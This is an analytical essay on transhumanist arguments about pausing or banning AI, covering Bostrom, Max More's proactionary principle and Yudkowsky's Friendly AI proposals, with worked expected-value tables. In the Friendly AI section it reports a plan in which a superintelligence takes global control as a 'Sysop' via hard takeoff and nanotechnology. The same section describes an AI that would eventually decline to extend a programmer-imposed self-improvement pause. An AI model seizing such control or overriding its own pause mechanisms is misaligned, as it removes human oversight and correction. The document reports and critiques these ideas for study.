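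In practice Bostrom did not call for such a halt in 2002. He wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would help to reduce other risks, especially by shortening the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and an adequate defence against them. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself "at some point no matter what", and that it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He favoured slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, among which he counted superintelligence. Yudkowsky had made much the same case for racing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived.

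These reasons concerned survival and feasibility. Bostrom had no general objection to halting technologies, and he was willing to restrict some by extreme means. If general-purpose nanotechnology were about to spread before anyone had a defence against it, he wanted its uses limited until there was one. As a last resort, he would have accepted a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to cooperate. His hopes for a posthuman future entered his argument through his definition of catastrophe, which put a permanent ban in the same class as extinction. But he thought a "crunch", his term for an outcome of this kind, much less likely than sudden extinction, and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking.

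### Whether possible people have a claim on us

Bostrom estimates that about 10²⁹ potential people fail to exist for every second that space colonization is delayed, and nobody grieves for them. A couple who decide against a third child do not wrong that child, because no such child exists. If possible people have no claim on anyone, failing to create them harms nobody, and a permanent ban on AI deprives only people who are alive or will be born anyway.

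This objection removes most of Bostrom's reason for calling a ban a catastrophe, but also his reason for patience. It leaves the person-affecting view, on which waiting is bad for old people because they may die before AI can help them. A critic of transhumanism who dismisses possible people therefore has a stronger argument for hurrying, unless she also thinks, like the king's adviser in Bostrom's fable, that death in old age is no great loss.

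In 2013 Bostrom quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would destroy all of humanity's future. If only existing people count, the view he expected from most people is right, because with 8.2 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion and the second only about 82 million more. Readers who find Parfit's answer persuasive are giving some weight to people who may never exist.

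Bostrom also argued that other moral outlooks support reducing existential risk. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, and the lives of people's grandchildren. Adams's view gives a good reason to prevent extinction but a much weaker one to oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence, since most of what he listed could continue without it. Bostrom also mentioned the philosopher James Lenman, who thought it matters little when humanity dies out, so long as it is not too soon. People with very different values can agree that extinction in this century would be terrible, but far fewer of them would say the same about humans staying roughly as they are.

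### A halt that nobody lifts

Someone who supports a long halt for the sake of the far future has to worry that the halt will never end. Let q be the chance that it never ends, and suppose again that the halt would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5. Without a halt, the long future has a 90 percent chance. With one, its chance is 95 percent × (1 − q), so the halt is worthwhile only if q is below about 5 percent. If the halt would cut the risk from 50 percent to 40, q can be as high as 17 percent, and if it would cut the risk from 95 percent to 85, q can be as high as 67 percent. People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore accept a much larger chance that a temporary halt will become permanent than people who think it is fairly safe. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists a pause that hardens into a "de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong.

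A ban would have to last almost forever to count as "permanent" here. By the impersonal calculation, a ban that lasted a thousand years and then ended safely would do only as much harm as raising existential risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Few laws or governments have lasted that long, and Bostrom himself argued that the longer the period, the less likely technology is to stay at the same level throughout.

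A ban on AI might never end, or it might end badly. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind-altering drugs might make it impossible to overthrow a regime that blocked new technology. In the past, countries that fell behind could learn from others that had not, but under a worldwide ban there would be nobody to learn from. If the ban ended because civilisation collapsed, or because a careless group built a superintelligence in secret, the delay might have made nobody safer.

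### Who counts as humanity

For Bostrom, a posthuman future could still be humanity's future. By the extinction of humanity he meant the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without humanity becoming extinct. He argued that there is no reason to think that what people value depends on belonging to a biological species. He wrote that transforming human nature might be very desirable, depending on what people became, and that ruling it out for ever might itself be an existential catastrophe. But he would count it as a catastrophe if unconscious machines replaced humans, however rich and capable those machines were.

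If only biological humans count, Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost per second of delay falls from 10²⁹ to ten trillion, his second estimate. The case for patience is unaffected, because the number of lives cancels out of the calculation. But the case for building a superintelligence becomes weaker, because its dangers then include happy, conscious machines peacefully replacing humanity, which Bostrom might have called a success. Anyone who counts only biological humans and expects that outcome from any superintelligence should prefer a permanent ban, since the 10¹⁶ human lives still possible on Earth would be better than none.

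It matters a great deal whether people become posthuman or are replaced. In 2002 Bostrom described posthumans as something "we might one day be able to become", which is what most of the Extropians hoped for themselves. A woman who lived for 500 years and kept improving her memory might change no more abruptly than a child growing up. Moravec's robots, however, would replace humans. Bostrom's definition of humanity can cover both cases. Readers who count only the first as survival can still want the cures and the long lives, but they have no reason to regret a ban that stopped robots from replacing humans.

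## The proactionary principle against precaution

Max More hoped that people would become posthuman by merging with their machines, so Bill Joy's call to give up the machines was an attack on what More had worked for since the 1980s. He answered within weeks with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which went up on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May. On 18 May he issued a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), which named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies.

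In one part of the essay, More argued that relinquishment could not work, and in the other that trying it would be unethical. Four years later he based the proactionary principle on the same outlook.

### Why relinquishment could not work

Joy's plan depended on the whole species agreeing to hold back. Max More thought that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that could bring them health, wealth and military power. His evidence was the atomic bomb, which had spread even though it was terrifying and fairly easy to detect.

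The bomb is a weaker example than More made it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. When More wrote in 2000, eight did, counting Israel. Treaties and diplomatic pressure had greatly slowed the spread without stopping it. A similar result would be poor for a permanent ban on AI but good for a halt of ten or twenty years.

More also thought that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible developers would stop while people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" carried on. He called this unilateral disarmament. He wanted open societies to speed up instead, so they would have the best defences when an attack or accident came from elsewhere.

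He took runaway AI seriously, ranking it with nanotechnology as a real danger and dismissing genetic engineering as insignificant by comparison. But his main answer was to absorb the technology, an approach he called "embrace and extend", a slogan borrowed from business strategists. He argued that the faster people took advances in computing into their bodies and organisations, the smaller the risk that the technology would escape their control. He gave no evidence for this. It would work only if people could connect themselves to computers about as fast as the computers improved, and a program that rewrote its own code, like Yudkowsky's seed AI, might improve too quickly for that.

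### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

More wrote that Kurzweil had already made the case that Joy's plan was not feasible. Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would need a totalitarian state to enforce it, would deprive people of the benefits, and would drive the work underground to the least responsible developers. But he did favour "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs and carry on with the rest of the field.

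Nanotechnology illustrates what More had in mind. Researchers could agree never to build a molecular machine that can copy itself in the open environment. Drexler recommended machines that would stop working without some ingredient rare in nature. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines receive their instructions from an external computer, so a machine cut off from the broadcast cannot make copies. More approved of all three ideas, though he expected careless or hostile developers to refuse even these limits.

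Kurzweil also pointed to computer viruses. They copy themselves and do damage, but people have built defences that keep the damage tolerable without giving up computers. The example is encouraging only for dangers that people can survive several times, because programmers improved their defences by studying viruses that had already spread.

Fine-grained relinquishment is harder to apply to AI than to nanotechnology. A molecular machine can be useful without being able to copy itself outdoors, so researchers lose little by giving that ability up. A superintelligence's general ability to plan and do research might let it cure ageing, but the same ability might make it dangerous. A rule against training the most capable systems is narrower than Joy's relinquishment and would leave most AI research alone, but while it lasted, transhumanists would have to give up what they wanted most.

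### Joy's wager and the value of survival

In the ethical part of his essay, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that since reason cannot settle whether God exists, people should bet on belief, because they give up little and may gain an eternity in heaven. As More read him, Joy similarly argued that people should choose relinquishment because it requires little sacrifice and might prevent extinction. More thought that both men had set up the bet to favor their conclusion. In his view, global relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding and would do enormous harm, because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies could end.

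The comparison with Pascal is only partly fair. Philosophers distrust Pascal's argument because an infinite reward outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Joy cited high estimates of extinction risk, so his argument did not need an infinite reward or a remote possibility. But More was right that nobody can recommend relinquishment without estimating what would be lost, and Joy had granted the benefits without trying to measure them.

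Ageing was a large part of that cost in More's view. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time, as a "serial extinction" of humanity. He expected people in the future to look back with horror and wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never for faster research on ageing. The phrase "serial extinction" leaves out future generations, who would exist after a century of ordinary deaths but not after a real extinction, so it is most persuasive on a person-affecting view.

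Near the end, More set aside, for the sake of argument, his claim that relinquishment would fail. He argued that even if it improved the odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and "intellectual, emotional, and spiritual progress". He found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate" and quoted a passage from Nietzsche in which life would rather perish than stop overcoming itself.

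This is unusually direct evidence of a value reason, because More still objected after imagining the practical obstacle gone. But he did not say how large an improvement in the odds he would turn down, and a person might refuse to give up AI for one extra percentage point but agree for fifty. He was also answering a proposal with no end date, so the passage does not show that he would have refused a ten-year halt.

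More himself thought that he and Joy disagreed both about the facts and about basic values. His main premises divide like this:

| Premise | Fact or value | Does it still count against a halt that everyone obeys? |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of people will never all agree to stop | Fact | No |
| A partial halt leaves the technology to the worst people | Fact | No |
| Enforcing a halt would take frightening coercion | Both | Only if people obey out of fear |
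| The technologies could end most disease and ageing | Fact | Yes |
| It is wrong to let preventable suffering continue | Value | Yes |
| Better odds of survival do not always outweigh knowledge and progress | Value | Yes |

The premise about suffering supports his conclusion only if the technologies would prevent the suffering sooner than the alternatives would. The premise about knowledge and progress does not depend on such a forecast, so it is harder to refute, though people with other values can more easily ignore it.

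### The two principles side by side

The proactionary principle came out of the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, whose keynote speakers included Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey. In the first version, *The Proactionary Principle*, More argued against the precautionary principle, which was by then part of many environmental treaties. His examples included genetically modified crops, chlorine, and Alar, a chemical for regulating apple growth that went off the market in 1989 after a public scare about cancer. He did not discuss AI. The longevity blog Fight Aging!, in its own *The Proactionary Principle*, welcomed the principle as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies and longer life. In a later talk, More (2006) called Joy's proposal "precautionary relinquishment", treating it as another case of the same mistake.

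The precautionary principle has many versions. More quoted the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in Wisconsin in the late 1990s. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder, covering only serious or irreversible damage and supporting only cost-effective measures. More described the difference but rejected every version as biased against progress.

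Max More kept revising his list of the principle's components. The first version had seven, and *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), version 1.2, has ten, although its introduction gives the number as nine.

| Component (July 2005) | Under the proactionary principle | Under the precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Whoever wants to restrict a technology must prove the case | Whoever wants to introduce it must prove the case (Wingspread) |
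| Objectivity | Use explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | Act before the science is complete |
| Comprehensiveness | Compare all options, and count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology | Take only cost-effective measures (Rio) |
| Openness | Consider everyone affected, and let them comment | The same (Wingspread) |
| Simplicity | Use no more complex a method than necessary | No rule |
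| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Do not wait for proof |
| Symmetry | Treat risks from technology and from nature alike | Guard against risks from human activities |
| Proportionality | Restrict only if harm is both probable and severe, and only in proportion | Act on any threat (Wingspread), or on serious or irreversible ones (Rio) |
| Priorities | Put people before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones | Irreversible damage is one ground for acting (Rio) |
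| Renewal | Set a trigger for looking at the decision again | No rule |

The gap between the proactionary and precautionary principles is narrower than More made it look. The Wingspread group also asked for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected, and for a comparison of all the alternatives, including doing nothing, but More did not quote that part. In November 2005, he sent a draft of *The Proactionary Principle* to the Extropy mailing list for comment (More, 2005). The draft merged the rules on triage and priorities and added a new one, "Respect Tradeoffs", under which people should choose between competing values for themselves where they can.

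The two sides disagree about the burden of proof and about what is lost by forbidding a technology. A 2007 economics blog post at Econlib praised More for understanding opportunity cost, since progress prevented by a ban is as much a loss as visible damage, even though nobody sees it. Kevin Kelly, who reworked the principle on his blog, The Technium, added that in a fast-changing world the harm from standing still may appear only later. More himself argued from history that if earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity, X-rays, or travel beyond walking distance.

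X-rays show both how people learn by trying and the limits of that approach. Many of the doctors and technicians who first used them developed burns or cancer, and their successors learned to use shields and smaller doses. In his 2006 talk, More criticised the precautionary principle for encouraging people to plan from an armchair when they would learn more by trying. But people can learn by trying only if enough of them survive the attempt.

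### A 5 percent chance of killing everyone

Suppose a company plans to train an AI system that everyone agrees has a 5 percent chance of killing everybody and will otherwise do enormous good. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 410 million expected deaths.

Under the Wingspread version, the company must not go ahead, because it cannot show that the system is safe. The milder Rio version also applies, since extinction is irreversible, but the company could argue that a halt is not cost-effective if it delays cures for millions of people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stressed a flaw in the Wingspread version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Restrictions can cause harm too, so a consistent believer in strong precaution would have to forbid many of them. Here the halt itself would threaten the health of everyone the system might have cured.

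More's rule on proportion requires a harm to be both probable and severe before it can justify a restriction. He set no figure for "significant" probability, but few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. He also allowed people to discount a harm they could adapt to, but nobody can adapt to extinction. So a supporter of the proactionary principle can accept a ban on this training run, though probably not on all AI research.

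Under More's principle, people should count the harm that restrictions do, and its followers could use this accounting to defend some pauses as well as to attack others. By the break-even calculation for deaths from ageing, a year's delay would have to cut a 5 percent risk by about 0.7 percentage points to justify the deaths it caused. If engineers could use the year to bring the risk down to 3 percent, a follower of the principle should support the delay. If nobody had any idea how to lower the risk, they should oppose it.

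The implications of the burden of proof are much less clear. Everyone in this example accepted the 5 percent, but real estimates are opinions, and people disagree enormously about them. More also did not say how much proof the advocates of a restriction need. If they must show that disaster is more likely than not, they could not stop a system with a 49 percent chance of killing everyone. If they need only show that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, 5 percent may be enough. The triage rule weakens their case further because it puts proven threats, such as heart disease, ahead of hypothetical ones, and extinction by AI stays hypothetical until it happens.

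More's only instruction about irreversible loss comes at the end of his rule on priorities, where he told people to give priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, and to irreversible effects over transient ones. He did not say what to do when these two preferences conflict. Deaths from ageing are certain, and they are irreversible for the people who die. Extinction is less certain, but it would also prevent all later generations from being born. None of the ten components mentions future generations, and the list leaves open whether extinction deserves extra weight.

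Some of the other components assume that people can correct their mistakes. Officials can review a halt after five years and lift it, but no review could undo a training run that killed everyone. Compensation, which More preferred to prohibition, would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. People also cannot make their own trade-offs when a single training run exposes everyone to the risk. A woman of 80 might gladly accept a 5 percent risk for a chance of living to 300, while a father of small children might not.

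### Critics and a defender

Philosophers have looked for a version of precaution that fits such cases better. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, argued that people can reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, the other options might lead to an outcome they could not accept, and they care little about what they might gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.

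Many people would say that superintelligence meets all three conditions. Transhumanists would dispute the condition about gains, because the safe option guarantees them only an ordinary lifespan and they care intensely about having more than that. Max More plainly rejects this condition when he says that mere survival is inadequate. A better estimate of the risk would not settle this part of his disagreement with Joy.

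J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and Acting*, argued that the two principles differ less in policy-making than their supporters suppose. The example of the 5 percent risk partly supports this, because people who agree on the probabilities and on what a delay would achieve can reach the same decision using either principle. The principles differ mainly when evidence is poor, and evidence about superintelligence is very poor.

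The principle's best-known academic defender is Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, he traced precaution back to a German rule for conserving forests so that each generation would have as much wood as the last. He thought precaution still assumed a similarly static world. The proactionary alternative puts promoting humanity ahead of protecting it. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), written with the lawyer Veronika Lipińska, Fuller wanted the state to encourage people to take risks and to compensate those who were harmed.

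Fuller admitted that hope can mislead people. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he said that the psychology behind the proactionary principle had also contributed to the global financial crisis, but that over a longer period a version of it had proved right. That long record is evidence about technologies that can fail many times, as banks do, but it provides little evidence about a technology whose first failure could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

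### More on pausing AI since 2023

More applied the principle to AI at length in 2023, in the essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood, who shares More's hopes for superintelligence, disputed it that June in *The rise of AI*. Wood (2023) argued that More wrote as if people had to choose between stopping AI and hurrying towards its benefits. Wood wanted to slow down and look for a safe route. He would allow trial and error where a failure causes only "harm", and use much stricter rules where it could cause "ruin" across the world, a distinction that More's ten components lack.

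More and Wood also disagreed about how to estimate the risk. More had cited the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that would all have to hold for AI to cause a catastrophe, such as that the AI is deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be about 0.4 percent. Wood replied that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, whose probabilities add up. Ten independent routes at 0.4 percent each would come to nearly 4 percent. In a comment on Wood's post, More wrote that he had been uneasy about the multiplication himself. He agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but still thought the list mostly suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

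In the same comment, More denied that he wanted AI as fast as possible. He wrote that his essay had listed measures that would slow development, including holding developers and users liable for damage. He most wanted to avoid a central department of AI. Agencies, he argued, respond to their own incentives and fall under the influence of the firms they regulate, and he gave the American nuclear regulator as an example. More had already called himself leery of "coercive political solutions" in the 2003 *Principles of Extropy*.

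Liability has an obvious weakness here, since nobody can sue after an extinction. But if dangerous systems mostly fail in smaller ways before one causes an extinction, courts could make developers pay for the near misses, and other developers would become more careful. This also depends on developers having enough money for the threat of damages to deter them.

More has been blunter about pauses. In late 2025 he published a post on two analogies that supporters of a pause use. One is the worry before the first atomic test in 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists checked by calculation. The other is the ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In his own summary, reproduced in Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, he argues that both "fail completely" because they involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, whereas AI is global, diffuse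 and uncertain. AI's global, diffuse nature is a good reason to doubt that a pause would hold. Uncertainty about its risks is a weaker objection, since the physicists of 1945 would have had more reason to wait if they had been unable to do the calculation.

More returned to ageing in January 2026, in an online debate with Yudkowsky, who by then wanted an international treaty against superintelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a self-described transhumanist, reports that More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, which could prevent everyone now alive from dying of ageing. This repeated the "serial extinction" argument from 2000.

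But More no longer expects the rescue to come quickly. In June 2025 his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", a post on how economics and other non-technical factors would slow the practical effects of AI. In *A conversation with Max More*, his friend Giulio Prisco reports that More doubted, in their recorded talk, that current systems would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, few of the lives he wants to save would be lost by pausing such systems for a year or two, and his case against a pause would have to depend mostly on his distrust of whoever enforced it.

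## Friendly AI as a means to utopia

Max More expected people to become posthuman through millions of separate choices, while Yudkowsky expected one machine to make it possible for everyone at once, if someone built it correctly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI able to make plans in the real world.

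The definition combines safety, meaning that the AI harms nobody, with doing people as much good as possible. An AI that does both is a route to utopia. A halt also prevents harm from AI for as long as it holds, so someone who wants only safety can accept it as a substitute for Friendly AI, but someone who wants the benefits cannot, because a halt does not provide them.

The 2001 paper proposes many safety measures, including a counter to limit unsupervised self-improvement. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, the counter would stop it from seeking more once 50,000 had piled up without a programmer's approval, and would shut it down at 51,000. Yudkowsky thought every self-improving system should have one, however primitive. During such a pause, which he called a "controlled ascent", the programmers could catch up with the machine. But he added that a permanent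 delay was "probably impossible to justify" in any sound system of goals. So the counter could delay an AI on its way to superintelligence, but a Friendly AI would eventually decline to extend the delay.

He summed up the benefits as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". A program that only stopped itself in time would not bring these benefits.

### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

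Yudkowsky called the machine he hoped for the Transition Guide. It would be a Friendly AI well above human level, able to influence the world in ways that no group of humans could. It would have to decide what to do with its power and how much of the future it ought to decide at all. He saw no good reason for it not to race "at maximum speed" to superintelligence and the greatest power it could get. Humans abuse power, he argued, because evolution favored ancestors who did, and a designed mind need not share that tendency. He admitted that his verdict depended entirely on this being true.

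He thought the Guide would probably set up what he called a Sysop (system operator), a single AI that would act as the operating system of the Solar System and, later, of all the space that humans settled. It would enforce a few basic rules, much as a computer's operating system stops one program from overwriting another. People could do as they liked with any matter they owned, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house would get something like an error message.

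Yudkowsky argued for having only one such AI by considering the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as uploads in many independent communities. He saw two ways for such a world to go wrong, both of which a Sysop would prevent. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressive superintelligence could destroy everyone else, and with enough superintelligences one of them is bound to be aggressive. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would pass one half at the 36th AI. If defence is easier than attack, peaceful communities are secure, but nobody outside can rescue the victims of a community whose rulers create and torture trillions of people.

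He expected events to go roughly like this:

1. The AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a very fast climb from modest ability to far beyond the human level.
2. It develops nanotechnology by the quickest available path. It might work out how proteins fold, order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, and have another turn the DNA into proteins that serve as its first molecular machines.
3. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
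4. The Sysop spreads microscopic machines across the Earth.
5. Everyone alive gets a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth, either for good or for long enough to think about it.

Even without the Sun, a six-billionth of the Solar System is about 4 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, roughly the mass of an asteroid 65 kilometres across. Anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough to live on, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty. Those who stayed behind, whom he called "pedestrians", would keep the Earth and their rights.

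The second step now looks too optimistic. Since 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of most known proteins, but general-purpose nanotechnology has not followed. Yudkowsky was imagining a much more capable mind than AlphaFold, and he did not think his Guide would strictly need nanotechnology. Still, the example suggests that solving one hard scientific problem is not enough to produce the technology that depends on it.

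Yudkowsky expected all this to end in "apotheosis", by which he meant the best world that the laws of physics and individual rights would allow. People would live without end and keep growing in intelligence and strength of personality. He had never heard a good argument that pain and death were good, but he did not want to write that opinion into the Guide, which needed enough philosophy of its own to find out whether he was wrong. He also thought that his whole vision might be as mistaken as the best guesses of people a thousand years ago.

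The Sysop would in effect enforce a permanent worldwide ban on building a hostile superintelligence, or even on creating and tormenting a conscious AI on a home computer. In the same paper, Yudkowsky dismissed Joy's relinquishment as beyond the power of any human institution. He thought a superintelligence could enforce such a prohibition, which gave him a further reason to want one.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

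Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what a Friendly AI should aim at. He started with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this would not help him much by handing him box A. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B, which Fred would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was, his volition.

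He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had matured further together. For example, Fred might want to kill Steve out of hatred but tell himself that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, the machine would predict that a calmer Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

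Extrapolation of this kind can go wrong, and Yudkowsky named three measures of the trouble:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's later wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far the wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The machine would act only where many people's volitions agreed. A strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Stopping something would need less agreement than making it happen. For example, if our distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot grasp, the machine should perhaps keep us from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not make us fill our lives with them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut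 itself down.

Yudkowsky's 2001 and 2004 versions of Friendly AI differ in who decides what friendliness is. In 2001 he imagined being asked "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" and answered, "Absolutely nobody!" The AI itself would decide, as a mind with at least the moral depth of Martin Luther King. It would reason with mental processes that all humans share, but reach its own conclusions. In the 2004 version, the AI would work out what humans would conclude. Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that humanity's volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something external that an independent AI tried to satisfy.

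In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for researchers in machine ethics, Tarleton (2010) explained that programming any particular moral theory into a machine would run into many philosophical difficulties and immediate ethical ones, so the machine should discover the goals that people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky made the same point with the example of segregated buses in the American South, which were within living memory. A machine built with the moral rules of that time would have kept the buses segregated, and people in the future may be as appalled by something we now do every day as we are by segregation.

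Under the new proposal, a utopia of endless life was now a prediction of what people would choose, and the prediction could be wrong. If humanity's considered wish was to have no such machine, the machine was supposed to replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky's own hopes had not changed much. He described ageing and dying as a background rule of the present world, "the diametric opposite" of what he would prefer, and wrote of trillions or even octillions of future lives that he did not want to spoil.

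Two days after writing his essay on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved the rules about how much agreement the machine needed into the description and kept the basic proposal, though he warned that he might scrap it the next year. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, which is too strong. The other problems it lists are more serious. Nobody knew how to write such a program, and human values might not converge. If a devout believer and an atheist would still disagree after a million years of honest reflection, the machine would have no shared wish to act on, at least on the matters that divide them.

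### The promise in the institute's later papers

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky distinguished two ways that an attempt to build Friendly AI can fail. In a technical failure, the AI does not do what its builders intended, while in a philosophical failure it does what they intended but the result is still bad for people. Better engineering can prevent technical failure, but avoiding philosophical failure requires knowing what a good future is.

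By 2010 the institute's public case had become much more sober. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned that a broad range of AI designs could look safe at first and still cause human extinction, because a machine pursuing almost any goal would have uses for the energy and materials that people need. They left out the Sysop and the shares in the Solar System, and wrote that they were interested in analysis and "not storytelling". But they kept the idea of extrapolated volition without using the name, suggesting that an AI might do what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knew.

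They answered Bill Joy with two arguments. The first was that restricting AI would be undesirable because well-designed AI could help to eradicate diseases, avert nuclear risks and give people richer lives. The second was that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, partly because countries would want those same benefits. The second argument therefore relies on the same hopes as the first. If the benefits would be as good as they claimed, some people would break the treaty to get them. A sceptic who thinks the benefits are mostly fantasy should therefore expect a treaty to be somewhat easier to enforce, unless governments believe in the benefits.

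Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, and Salamon, one of its senior researchers, repeated the promise in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever smarter AIs, "could destroy everything we value", while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously "if we can achieve it". Their recommendations aimed to raise the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one. Making AI safer or slowing careless projects could serve that aim, but it treats an intelligence explosion of some kind as the goal.

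### When never building AI counts as a loss

The reasoning behind these papers can be shown on a scale where 0 is everyone dying next year and 100 is the future with Friendly AI. The score for never building AI depends on what a person wants. Suppose a 40-year-old woman thinks Friendly AI would give her another 800 years of life, and expects to live another 40 without it. If she values every year equally, she scores never building AI at 5. Her neighbour, who expects to have had enough of life by the age of 90, scores never building AI at 90.

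| Outcome | What happens | The woman's score | Her neighbour's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI | People live and die much as they do now | 5 | 90 |
| Somebody builds unsafe AI | Everyone dies | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody builds Friendly AI | Ageing, poverty and coercion end | 100 | 100 |

The neighbour thinks never building AI is a safe default that would lose little, while the woman thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction.

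People can't guarantee the third outcome, though, because an AI they build will be Friendly only with some probability. The expected score from building is that probability multiplied by 100.

| Chance that the AI is Friendly | Expected score from building | The woman's choice | Her neighbour's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | Build | Build |
| 50% | 50 | Build | Never build |
| 10% | 10 | Build | Never build |
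| 2% | 2 | Never build | Never build |

The two agree when success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless, and disagree in between. By these scores, the woman would accept a 94 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would refuse, even if they badly wanted to live for centuries. They might care more about their next 40 years than about the years from 500 to 540, or think it wrong to gamble with their neighbours' lives. If so, the score of 5 is too low, and never building AI is less of a loss than the sum implies.

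The tables assume that a ban would hold. Yudkowsky denied this and thought people reasoned badly about it. In his example, many people would prefer a 5 percent chance of avoiding all existential risk and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk to a plain 20 percent risk. The first option is far more dangerous, since its overall risk is about 86 percent (95 percent of 90 percent).

The scores can be added to his example. Suppose that careful builders would face a 20 percent risk, so building now scores 80. If people tried to ban AI instead and the ban failed, a careless group would build it with a 90 percent risk, which scores 10. Someone who cared only about survival would score a successful ban at 100, and should try for one if its chance of holding was above about 78 percent. Someone who scored it at 90 would need a chance above 87.5 percent. At a score of 80, the ban would have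 to be certain to hold just to equal building now. Anyone who scored it lower would reject even a perfect ban, so doubts about enforcement, though justified, would not affect their choice.

Someone with the woman's scores still has a strong reason to wait if waiting makes success more likely. Suppose a 20-year halt would raise the chance of Friendly AI from 50 to 80 percent. She would very probably live to 60, so she would do better with the halt. The more she values what Friendly AI could bring, the more each percentage point of safety is worth to her.

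The decision depends on whether the chance of success rises or falls with time, and in 2001 Yudkowsky thought it would fall. More computing power would let less and less skilled people build an AI, until one might arise by accident, and it would not make Friendliness any easier to achieve. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough for any AI at all. He expected Friendliness to add at most a tenth to the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI, and he hoped to succeed without ever coming close to failure. Utopia therefore seemed reachable, though he gave no figure for the chance of reaching it.

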